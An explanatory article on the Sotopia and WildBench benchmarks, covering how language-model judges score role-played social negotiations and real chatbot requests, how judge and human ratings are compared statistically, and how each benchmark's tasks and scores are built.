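# Sotopia and WildBench: benchmarks of social interaction and open-ended chat scored by language models

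## Why open-ended answers are graded by language models

Sotopia and WildBench are benchmarks, or sets of tasks with scoring rules, for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, put pairs of language models into role-played social encounters and scored how each one handled its role. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, gave models 1,024 difficult requests that people had typed into a chatbot. In both benchmarks, another language model grades the results using written instructions rather than an answer key. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge, and they disagree about how much to trust its grades.

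### A chair and an essay

In one Sotopia scenario, someone is selling an antique chair on a patio for $100. The model playing the buyer has the goal of paying $80 and the model playing the seller has the goal of getting $90, so no price meets both goals. Neither model can see the other's goal.

Suppose the two settle on $85. Each has missed its target by $5, which a simple rule could compute. But the buyer may have reached that price through friendly talk or by lying about a cheaper chair next door, and most people watching would grade the two differently. They might also ask whether the buyer stayed in character or soured relations with a neighbour over $5. Nobody can list in advance every conversation that deserves full marks.

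One WildBench request asks for an essay on how the G20 summit affects the world economy, trade, development and the role of young people. The user wants more than 1,200 words, "beautiful and poetic" language, a large vocabulary, plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. A short program can check the word count, but not whether the prose is beautiful or the Indian history is relevant to the argument. Matching the text against a reference essay would also be unreliable, because two excellent essays might have no sentences in common.

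### The older options

The easiest way around the problem is to ask only questions that have an answer key. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, is multiple-choice, so scoring it is simple and exact. But a model's score on such questions can be a poor guide to how well it converses. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA-7B, a model with no training as a chat assistant, with a version of Vicuna-7B, the same model after further training on about 3,000 good conversations. The extra training raised the MMLU score from 35.2 to 37.3 and the average grade on open-ended questions from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. An LLM judge gave those grades, so the comparison is a bit circular, and the researchers noted that a small set of conversations can teach a model a style the judge favours.

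Another option is to compare the answer with a human-written reference. BLEU and ROUGE, two measures from research on translation and summarisation, count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. This works acceptably when good answers resemble one another. For the G20 essay, the score would depend on similarity to whichever essay someone had written as the reference, and a near copy with its facts reversed would score close to the top.

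Paid human raters avoid both problems, but they are slow. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked graduate students to compare pairs of answers and check the facts with a search engine, and each comparison took three to five minutes. At that pace, one person would need between 51 and 85 hours to judge a single model on WildBench's 1,024 tasks. Lin and colleagues say their cheaper LLM-judged score takes ten minutes and costs $5.

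### MT-Bench and the spread of LLM judges

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They and others had already tried using language models to grade answers informally, but the paper was the first to compare the models' judgments with people's systematically. Its test set, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and then OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and picked the better one. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

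The researchers also showed raters GPT-4's verdict where it differed from their own. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4's verdict may have reflected something they missed, or its reasoning may just have sounded persuasive. The same paper documented several biases, including a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first.

The method spread quickly anyway, and I would guess that price mattered as much as the 85%.

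By 2024, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench all used LLM judges. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how such judges are also used in training, where their verdicts influence what a model learns.

### Individual scoring and pairwise comparison

A judge can grade in two formats. In individual scoring, which Sotopia and WildBench's WB-Score use, the judge gives one output a number without seeing another. In pairwise comparison, which WildBench's WB-Reward uses, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie.

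Comparing every pair of 40 models takes 780 judgments per task, while grading each model individually takes 40. WildBench reduces the number of comparisons by pairing each model with only three fixed opponents. Individual grades on a scale from 1 to 10 can hide small differences, and Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores would probably shift more than comparisons if the judge model changed. They also found that GPT-4's verdicts in the two formats matched 97% of the time when neither format produced a tie, but 70% of the time when ties were included. The formats therefore rarely picked opposite winners, but they often disagreed about whether there was a winner.

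### Chatbot Arena and its ratings

Chatbot Arena is the best-known source of pairwise human judgments, and WildBench's designers judged their benchmark against it. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they saw no way to get so many visitors to grade by the same standard. The project is now a company called Arena. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it has collected more than 10 million comparisons and sells evaluations to AI labs.

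Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model gets a strength, and the difference between two strengths fixes the chance of a win:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the strengths of A and B. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one, and two models that were never paired can still be compared through shared opponents. Arena's *FAQ* likens the result to the Elo ratings of chess players. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time.

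Small rating gaps mean very little. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of the rankings, listed the top two models at 1507 ± 5 and 1505 ± 4 for the first week of September 2026. A two-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 50.3%, and the margins of error mostly overlap.

Human voters' standards also change over time, which matters when choosing between comparisons and absolute scores. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed in that time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. People had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which answer was better. A rating built from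 comparisons should avoid most of this drift, whereas a human score of 7 out of 10 from 2023 may not mean the same thing a year later.

### Correlation and agreement

Researchers use two kinds of statistics to compare an LLM judge with human raters, and the same judge can look very different depending on which kind they use. Suppose four models each answer ten requests, and human raters and an LLM judge each mark every answer as acceptable or not.

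| Model | Raters accept | Judge accepts | Both accept | Both reject | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 of 10 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The judge's totals equal the raters' totals, so the correlation is 1. Rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, is also 1. Spearman's version applies the Pearson formula to ranks, and Kendall's compares the number of model pairs in the same order with the number in reverse order. If the judge had accepted 9, 4, 3 and 2 answers, the rank correlation would still be 1, but the Pearson correlation would drop to 0.91.

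Yet the judge and the raters disagree on 16 of the 40 answers. The errors cancel out in each model's total because the judge wrongly accepts two of the model's answers and wrongly rejects two others. Anyone who used this judge to find model D's good answers would get two bad ones among them.

Even the 60% agreement overstates how good the judge is. Both sides accept half of all answers, so they would agree 50% of the time if they chose at random. Chance-corrected agreement, usually called kappa, accounts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

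Real judges do better than this invented one, but they too match people more closely on overall win rates than on individual battles. In a sample of Arena battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, Chiang and colleagues found that a GPT-4 judge agreed with the visitor's vote 75.6% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo's overall win rate was still similar, at 78.8% according to the judge and 81.2% according to visitors.

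The MT-Bench figures are also lower when corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Excluding ties, random picking would give 50% agreement, so 85% becomes 0.70. Including ties, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed 66% of the time and the chance level was 33%, so the corrected figure is about 0.49. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for pairs in which one model was much stronger.

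For WildBench, Lin and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.98 between WB-Reward and Arena ratings across six top models. For Sotopia, Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between GPT-4's scores and human scores for how far a model achieved its private goal, measured across individual performances. The higher number does not mean that WildBench's judge is better, because averaging over a thousand tasks hides errors that remain visible in a single conversation.

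### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability its makers say it measures. A judge can be perfectly consistent and still lack it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck on one reading. Agreement with people doesn't guarantee construct validity either. Tan and colleagues point out that crowd voters can prefer a plausible wrong answer to a correct one when the problem is hard.

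A method effect is a similarity between two sets of scores that comes from how they were measured rather than from a shared ability. If one judge rates both a character's believability and its success in a negotiation, the two scores may rise together only because fluent writing raises both. Psychologists look for such effects by measuring several traits with several methods, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies this kind of check to language models.

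Researchers have taken three positions on LLM judges. Some would let a judge replace human raters after checking its scores against theirs on the same task. Others argue that even high agreement with people does not show what a score measures. A third group would use game rules or human votes for scoring instead.

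## How Sotopia stages and scores a social encounter

A Sotopia task combines a scenario, two characters and a private goal for each character. In the chair sale, both models read about the chair and its $100 price, but each reads only its own target price, $80 for the buyer or $90 for the seller. Each model also receives a character to play and may receive some of the other character's details.

### Characters and relationships

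A character profile gives a name, age, gender, pronouns and occupation, along with personality traits, moral values, personal values and a decision-making style. It also includes one piece of public information and one secret. Sasha Ramirez, for example, is an outgoing but anxious 42-year-old police officer who values authority and pleasure. Her secret is that she covered up something her brother did.

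The relationship between the two characters determines how much of this the partner can read. Zhou and colleagues use five types of relationship, each with a fixed rule.

| Relationship | What a model can read about the other character |
|---|---|
| Family, friends or romantic partners | The whole profile except the secret |
| Acquaintances | Name, occupation, pronouns and public information |
| Strangers | Nothing |

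A buyer who is a stranger to the seller therefore starts bargaining without even knowing the seller's name. A friend could use what the seller's profile reveals. The best tactic in a scenario can also change with the characters. Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. Pointing out that texting is rude may work best with a partner who values conformity, while a caring partner may respond better to hearing that it hurts.

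Some scenarios only make sense for certain relationships, so each scenario restricts which characters can appear in it. A family dinner, for example, needs relatives, unlike a search for mutual friends at a party.

### Turns and actions

The two models take turns. On each turn, a model can speak, communicate without words ("smile and nod"), take a physical action ("call 911"), do nothing, or leave. For the first three, it also writes a short text with the content of the action.

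The setting, such as the patio, exists only in text. The program adds each action to a running transcript, which both models read before their next turn. In one scenario, two friends are camping on a cold night, and one wants to keep the only blanket while the other wants to share it. The friend with the blanket refuses to share, so the other puts on more clothes and moves away. The program doesn't check whether there were more clothes in the tent. Likewise, if the characters in the chair sale settle on $85, the agreement is recorded only in the transcript, where the judge has to find it.

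Each episode in the benchmark has two characters and ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns. Zhou and colleagues chose that limit because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it. The characters take strict turns, which keeps the program simple but rules out interruptions.

The instructions to the players affect how long they keep trying. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reprints a prompt for the hardest Sotopia tasks. It instructs the model to pursue its goal in a way that fits the character and to keep the conversation natural, without repeating what others have said. The model may leave once it has achieved its goals, or if it feels uncomfortable, finds the conversation uninteresting or loses patience. The rules therefore allow a seller to walk away from a low offer, though this may lower the seller's goal score.

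### Who wrote the tasks

GPT-4 wrote most of the material, and the researchers checked it. For 60 of the 90 scenarios, they took short situations from four existing datasets and asked GPT-4 to turn each into a scenario with two goals. They told it to look for a point on which the two sides might disagree at first and would have to work out together. Twenty situations came from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday social norms; 20 from Social IQa, a set of questions about social situations; 10 from Deal or No Deal, which contains negotiations over how to divide objects; and 10 from NormBank, another collection of norms.

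The other 30 scenarios came from templates filled in with data on bargaining over second-hand goods and on finding mutual friends. In the bargaining scenarios, the dataset supplies the item, the listed price and the buyer's target. The researchers computed the seller's target by dividing the listed price by one plus a random markup, so an item listed at $100 with an 11% markup has a target of about $90. They used GPT-4 only to make the wording fluent. Many of these goals also include a bonus for beating the target and a penalty for missing it by a lot.

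The researchers reviewed every scenario, edited some and discarded 10%. They also corrected a small share of the character profiles, such as those whose pronouns contradicted the stated gender. The final cast has 20 men, 18 women and two nonbinary characters, aged 21 to 63. GPT-4 proposed how pairs of characters know each other, and the researchers corrected those proposals. The paper's main text gives 90 relationships, but its appendix lists 120 pairs plus 30 pairs of strangers.

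For each of the 90 scenarios, Zhou and colleagues drew five suitable pairs from the 40 characters, giving 450 tasks. GPT-4 was also one of the models playing the characters, and it judged every episode.

### Seven scores for each character

When an episode ends, the judge reads it and scores each character on the seven dimensions of Sotopia-Eval, the benchmark's grading scheme. For each dimension, it must write out its reasoning and then give a whole-number score. The researchers set the judge's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 so that repeated gradings would be stable. They set the players' temperature to 1 to make the conversations more varied.

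| Dimension | Range | What the judge has to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | What the character's goals were and how far it achieved them |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the character behaved naturally, without confusing its identity, repeating others for no reason or being overly polite, and whether its actions fitted its traits and values |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | What the character learned, and whether it was new and important to that character |
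| Relationship | −5 to 5 | How the relationship changed, and whether the character's reputation or social status changed with it |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What the character gained or lost, from money and food to jobs and stock |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | What the character wanted to hide, including its intentions, and whether it leaked any of it |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the character broke any moral rules or laws |

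The last two dimensions have no positive scores because Zhou and colleagues regard keeping secrets and following rules as a baseline.

The judge gets little guidance on scores between the ends of each range. For goal completion, 0 means minimal achievement and 10 means complete achievement. A buyer who wanted the chair for $80 and paid $85 belongs somewhere in between, but no formula converts the extra $5 into points. The human raters who scored a sample of episodes were also given worked examples. A relationship score of 5 was for something like strangers becoming best friends, −5 was for people who would never speak to each other again, and a free pizza counted as one point of material benefit. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 a verbal description of each part of the scale, but this did not bring its scores closer to the human ones.

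The dimensions also overlap and can conflict. A lower price raises the buyer's goal score and can also raise the financial score. A buyer who announces "my limit is $80" may lose points for revealing an intention, although that openness might have built trust and improved the relationship. The scoring scheme has no rule for settling such trade-offs and records a separate score for each dimension.

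### What the overall score adds up

The overall score is the plain average of the seven. Here is the calculation for GPT-4 in 2023, using its average scores across all the models it was paired with. The terms are goal, believability, knowledge, relationship, financial benefit, secret and social rules, in that order:

(7.62 + 9.28 + 3.73 + 1.94 + 0.81 − 0.14 − 0.07) / 7 = 23.17 / 7 = 3.31

With the original ranges, the lowest possible average is (−5 − 5 − 10 − 10) / 7 = −4.29, and the highest is (10 + 10 + 10 + 5 + 5) / 7 = 5.71. GPT-4's score of 3.31 is about three-quarters of the way from the bottom to the top, so it is a better result than 3.31 would be on a scale from 0 to 10.

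Believability accounts for 9.28 of the 23.17 points, or 40% of the total, and goal completion accounts for 33%. Much of this imbalance arises because the dimensions' ranges have different endpoints, so perfect believability adds ten points while perfect discretion adds none. This does not affect the ranking of models, because every range is ten points wide and an extra point on any dimension raises the average by a seventh of a point.

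A dimension affects the ranking only to the extent that the models' scores on it differ. In 2023 GPT-4's seven scores added up to 10.09 points more than those of MPT-30b-chat, the weakest model tested. Goal completion accounted for 3.52 points of that gap, believability for 3.11 and knowledge for 1.62. On secrets and social rules combined, GPT-4 scored 0.05 points lower than MPT-30b-chat. These two dimensions have the same weight as the others, but they barely affected the ranking because every model scored close to 0 on both.

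Percentage gains also depend on where the scale puts zero. *ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes a model's social strategy during a conversation, and rescales each dimension so that the average lies between 0 and 1. If the rescaling follows the original ranges, models stay in the same order, but a 10% rise from a raw average of 3.31 becomes a 4.4% rise. The paper's reported overall gain of 16.6% is therefore hard to compare with a percentage computed from raw averages.

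Many researchers avoid the problem by looking mainly at the goal score, which *SAVOIR* (2026), for instance, calls the primary metric. This loses some of what made Sotopia unusual, since a character can reach its goal by lying or ruining a friendship.

### The 2023 results

Zhou and colleagues tested four models, pairing each with every model in the group. The table shows the scores GPT-4 gave each model, averaged over its partners. The last row is the unweighted average of the seven scores above it.

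| Dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b-chat | MPT-30b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 7.62 | 6.45 | 5.38 | 4.10 |
| Believability | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 | 6.17 |
| Knowledge | 3.73 | 3.40 | 3.11 | 2.11 |
| Relationship | 1.94 | 1.23 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Financial benefits | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Secret | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Social rules | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
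| Average | 3.31 | 2.93 | 2.52 | 1.87 |

These models are now several generations old, so the table is mainly of historical interest. Human raters did not score MPT-30b-chat, but they ranked the other three models in the same order.

The gap between GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 surprised the researchers because Llama-2 had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several benchmarks with fixed questions. In conversation, Llama-2 often dropped its character, failed to respond to its partner or failed to move the conversation forward. Zhou and colleagues suspected that Llama-2 had been trained on less human feedback and fewer real user conversations, but they did not test this.

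GPT-4 had no advantage in keeping secrets. In one scenario, two prisoners talk shortly before one goes to the execution chamber, and Sasha Ramirez has to persuade the other to confess. The model playing Sasha opened the conversation by revealing what she had done for her brother. This may have been a tactic, since one confession can invite another, but the secret score penalises it.

Some of the better moments would be hard to anticipate in an answer key. When a friend on a road trip asked GPT-4's character to take a turn driving, GPT-4 suggested pulling over instead so that both could rest.

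A model's score also depended on its partner. In one scenario, the characters had to find out whether they had a friend in common. Llama-2 kept failing to answer GPT-4's question. GPT-4 pointed this out, but the conversation never recovered and both characters failed. Most Sotopia scenarios need some cooperation, so weak partners tended to lower the scores of the models they talked to. A Sotopia score therefore describes a model together with a partner or set of partners.

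### Sotopia-hard and the human players

To compare GPT-4 with people, Zhou and colleagues selected a smaller set of tasks, Sotopia-hard. They measured each task's difficulty as the gap between a high score (the average of all models plus three standard deviations) and a low score (GPT-4's average minus three standard deviations). They limited both scores to the scale's range and kept the 20 tasks with the largest gaps.

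This method counts inconsistency as difficulty, so a task that GPT-4 usually does well but sometimes does badly can rank as high as one it regularly does badly. For example, suppose tasks are scored from 0 to 10 and a good result is 10. If GPT-4 averages 5 on a task with a standard deviation of 1, its bad result is 2 and the gap is 8. If it averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2, the gap is also 8.

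People then played the characters through a chat interface, without knowing whether their partner was a person or GPT-4. The researchers collected 40 conversations between a person and GPT-4 and 20 between two people. On goal completion, the GPT-4 judge gave these averages:

| Player | Partner | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Human | 4.85 |
| Human | GPT-4 | 5.95 |
| Human | Human | 6.15 |

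Both human averages are significantly higher than GPT-4's. When human raters scored the same conversations, they gave 5.25 to GPT-4, 6.05 to people paired with each other and 6.53 to people paired with GPT-4. By these ratings, only the people paired with GPT-4 scored significantly higher than GPT-4.

The human lead almost disappears in the overall score, which averages the judge's seven scores. GPT-4 averaged 2.59, and the people it played with averaged 2.68. The people scored 1.10 points higher on goals but 0.60 lower on social rules, where GPT-4 had a perfect 0. The other dimensions barely differed.

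The transcripts suggest why GPT-4 scored lower than people on reaching its goals. In one scenario, a seller lists a new phone at $650 and aims to get $610, while the buyer aims to pay $454. As the buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened at $454, so any further haggling pushed the price above its target. A human buyer started at $400 and argued that the phone might be modified and came without a shop's warranty. When two characters had to choose music, GPT-4 tended to propose that each pick a few songs, while people kept pressing for the music they wanted. GPT-4 also averaged 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, partly because it kept restating the other character's point before answering.

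Zhou and colleagues chose these 20 tasks because GPT-4 did badly or inconsistently on them. Other models struggled with them too, but the researchers didn't select any tasks for being difficult for people. The results therefore show that people did better than GPT-4 on tasks where it was weak, but not whether they would do better across all 450 tasks.

Later papers describe a different Sotopia-hard. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, call it a subset of 14 scenarios. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) counts 70 hard cases among the full 450. These figures agree, since 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each make 70 tasks. Most likely, each of the original 20 tasks was one scenario with one particular pair, the 20 tasks came from 14 different scenarios, and later researchers used all five pairs for each scenario. None of these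 papers confirms this, but if it is right, "Sotopia-hard" now usually means a set more than three times as large as the one people played.

### Judges, models and scores in 2026

Researchers still use Sotopia, but GPT-4 is no longer the usual judge. A common replacement is GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, used it to score a range of models in two settings. In one, each model talked to a copy of itself. In the other, GPT-4o played the partner. These are the goal scores:

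| Model | All tasks, with itself | All tasks, with GPT-4o | Hard tasks, with itself | Hard tasks, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 8.19 | 6.97 | 6.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.29 | 8.42 | 6.33 | 6.64 |
| OpenAI o1 | 7.93 | 8.09 | 5.69 | 6.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.85 | 8.12 | 5.67 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.97 | 7.92 | 5.86 | 6.20 |

On the full set, the models score within about half a point of each other, and the choice of partner can change their ranking. DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than o1 and Gemini when each model talks to a copy of itself, but lower than both when the partner is GPT-4o. On the hard tasks, o1 scores almost a full point higher with GPT-4o as its partner than with a copy of itself. The three models at the bottom of the table are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. This helps them in mathematics but gives them no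 advantage over GPT-4o here.

*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, August 2026) also uses GPT-4o as both judge and partner. It reports a goal score of 8.78 on all tasks and 7.65 on the hard ones for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for Sotopia, compared with 8.19 and 6.97 for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o scores, and those of several other large models, match the 2025 results to the second decimal place, so Wang and colleagues probably copied them from there instead of running those older models again.

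In the *SocialRL* tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5, the newest large model in these papers, had a goal score of 8.66 on all tasks and 7.99 on the hard ones, averaged over four partners. The judge was DeepSeek-v4-flash, using the researchers' own prompts, and they report only goal and relationship scores. Their relationship prompt covers only how the partner's opinion of the character changed, while the original also covers wider reputation.

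GPT-5.5's scores reverse the partner effect from 2023. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 8.77 with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and 6.95 with another copy of itself. A plausible reason is that small models can now hold a coherent conversation but give in easily, while a second GPT-5.5 defends its own goal. Strong partners do not lower every model's score, however. On the full set of tasks, the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.07 with GPT-5.5 and 5.67 with another copy of itself.

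In *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, 446 of the judge's 450 ratings were usable on the first pass. One needed a retry, and three needed a reminder about the required format.

GPT-5.5's score of 7.99 is higher than the human scores of 5.95 and 6.15, but this doesn't show that models have overtaken people. The two tests used different judges, prompts and partners, and probably different sets of hard tasks. For a fair comparison, people would need to play the current hard tasks with the same partners as GPT-5.5, and the same judge would need to score both.

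## How WildBench selects requests and scores answers

A WildBench task is a message that a real person sent to a chatbot, along with any earlier messages in the conversation. The model under test writes only one answer, and unlike in Sotopia, no partner can raise or lower its score.

### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

The requests come from WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between chatbots and anonymous users. Lin and colleagues first filtered these automatically, removing requests shorter than 10 tokens (words or parts of words) or longer than 3,000. They also removed anything not in English and conversations with more than five turns, which tend to drift between topics. They excluded toxic conversations because they wanted to test ability rather than content moderation.

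WildBench finds near-duplicate requests with SentenceBERT, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. WildBench discards requests whose similarity to another request is above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, a cut-off chosen by looking at examples. It also keeps only the last conversation from each device, so that one frequent user can't fill the benchmark with a single kind of task.

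The request for an essay on the G20 summit passes these rules. It is 62 words long, written in English and inoffensive, and it might have been removed only if someone else had asked for almost the same essay.

Next, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus assessed the knowledge and reasoning each task needed and rated its difficulty on a five-point scale. Lin and colleagues removed a task only if all three models rated it "easy" or "very easy". These ratings are estimates of difficulty, whereas Zhou and colleagues chose the Sotopia-hard tasks using the scores that models had actually received.

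The researchers then drew a random sample of 1,500 tasks, aiming for a mix of categories similar to WildChat's, although the difficulty filter makes the requests less typical of everyday chatbot use. GPT-4-Turbo summarised what each user wanted, and human reviewers used the summaries to find and remove nonsensical tasks, leaving 1,024.

The tasks fall into 12 categories: information seeking, advice seeking, reasoning, planning, maths, data analysis, coding and debugging, editing, creative writing, role playing, brainstorming, and "others". A task can belong to more than one. For most comparisons, Lin and colleagues merge the categories into five groups.

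WildBench's requests are long by the standards of earlier benchmarks, averaging 979 characters compared with 406 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval, whose questions include "What is the capital of Australia?" Including earlier messages in the conversation, the average WildBench prompt is 3,402 characters.

More than a fifth of the tasks include earlier messages between the user and another chatbot. In an example on Lin and colleagues' conference poster, a user wants a spreadsheet formula that finds the last matching value in a column. The chatbot's formula doesn't work, the user complains, and the chatbot gives the same formula again. The user then asks for an alternative, and the model under test has to reply. Every model gets the same history, including the other chatbot's mistakes. In MT-Bench, the second question instead follows the model's own first answer, so a poor first answer can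 affect the second.

Lin and colleagues released a first version of the benchmark in March 2024 and the current one in May 2024, and planned regular updates with newer conversations. They also arranged to keep the conversations they had chosen out of WildChat's public dataset, because AI developers train on it. But they publish the WildBench tasks for other researchers to run, so this only reduces the risk that a model is trained on them by accident.

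### The checklist

Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for the judge. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the questions, and the researchers combined the two models' suggestions to avoid depending on the bias of one. They then checked that the questions were clear and relevant. For the G20 essay, Lin and colleagues give six of them, which ask in substance:

- Does the essay have more than 1,200 words?
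- Is the language beautiful and poetic, with an extensive vocabulary?
- Does it include plenty of facts and data on the summit's effects on the economy, trade and development?
- Does it discuss the role of young people in shaping the future?
- Does it refer to ancient Indian history?
- Does it have a clear and logical structure?

The first five questions restate what the user asked for, and the sixth adds a standard most readers would expect of an essay. None of the six is about whether the data is correct, so an essay with invented trade figures could satisfy the third question unless the judge independently detected the fabrication.

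The judge's prompt includes the checklist as a guide, with the instruction "do not limit your assessment to the checklist". The checklist questions have no point values, and no rule sets how much an essay should lose for failing one. If an otherwise superb essay is 1,150 words long, 50 short of the requested length, the judge has to decide how much the shortfall matters. It also has to estimate the essay's length, since the prompt doesn't include a word count.

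In a test by Lin and colleagues, the checklists slightly improved the correlation between WB-Score and Arena ratings. They also make the grades easier for a person to check, because the judge must write its analysis before giving a verdict.

WildBench uses GPT-4-Turbo at almost every stage of this process. The model was one of the chatbots in the WildChat conversations, and it rated the difficulty of the tasks, summarised them and helped write the checklists. It also judges the answers, is ranked on the leaderboard and is one of the three baseline models.

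### WB-Score: one answer at a time

For WB-Score, the judge reads the conversation, one answer and the checklist. It writes down the answer's strengths and weaknesses and then gives a score from 1 to 10, using these bands:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Very poor and makes no sense |
| 3–4 | Poor and gives the user no meaningful help |
| 5–6 | Fair, but with problems such as factual errors or missing information |
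| 7–8 | Good, but could be better |
| 9–10 | Perfect and helpful |

In the prompt printed in the paper's appendix, the description of scores 3 and 4 is missing the word "not", so it describes a poor answer as helping the user. The judge probably infers the intended meaning from the descriptions of the neighbouring scores.

The bands don't specify how to score a response that fits more than one of them. If the G20 essay is elegant and complete but gets one country's growth rate wrong, the factual error belongs in the 5–6 band, while the rest of the essay deserves an 8 or 9. The judge may also miss the error, because its prompt includes no sources to check the growth rate against.

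Lin and colleagues treat 5 as borderline acceptable and rescale the scores so that 5 becomes zero:

S′ = (S − 5) × 2

A 7 for an essay becomes (7 − 5) × 2 = 4, and a 3 becomes −4. Results can range from −8 to 10. WB-Score is their average over all tasks.

The leaderboard figures are larger than this formula allows. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model in the spring of 2024, has a published WB-Score of 65.3, although the formula cannot give more than 10. The leaderboard must therefore multiply the result by ten. Lin and colleagues scale up their pairwise scores in a similar way, listing them as 100 and 50 in the project's code repository but as 1 and 0.5 in the paper. Working backwards, GPT-4o's average grade from the judge was

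65.3 / 10 / 2 + 5 = 8.265

which is slightly above the top of the band for good answers.

Rescaling keeps the models in the same order but makes the gaps look larger. The lowest WB-Score on the paper's leaderboard, 6.2 for Google's small Gemma-2B, corresponds to an average grade of 5.31. All the published averages fall within a range of about three points on the ten-point scale. GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4-Turbo, 65.3 to 64.7, is 0.03 points on the original scale. One extra point on 31 of the 1,024 answers would produce that lead.

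### WB-Reward: comparison with three baselines

For WB-Reward, the judge gets the checklist and two answers, labelled A and B. It analyses each answer, notes where the two are equally good and where one is better, and then chooses one of five verdicts. The prompt includes an instruction to declare a tie "sparingly".

| Verdict on the model under test | Reward |
|---|---|
| Much better | +1 |
| Slightly better | +0.5 |
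| Tie | 0 |
| Slightly worse | −0.5 |
| Much worse | −1 |

The opposing answers come from, in order of strength, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat, which serve as baselines. Suppose a new model's G20 essay is slightly worse than GPT-4-Turbo's, slightly better than Haiku's and much better than Llama-2's. Its rewards are −0.5, +0.5 and +1, which average 0.33. WB-Reward is the average over all 1,024 tasks, and the leaderboard multiplies the result by 100.

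GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4-Turbo, 46.3 against Haiku and 59.3 against Llama-2, so its WB-Reward was

(1.5 + 46.3 + 59.3) / 3 = 35.7

The reward of 1.5 means GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were almost level. If every verdict between them had been a slight win, a slight loss or a tie, GPT-4o would have won about 31 more tasks than it lost. Larger rewards are harder to interpret because very different results can have the same average. A model that was slightly better than a baseline on every task would score 50, and so would a model that was much better on three-quarters of the tasks and much worse on the rest.

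### The length margin

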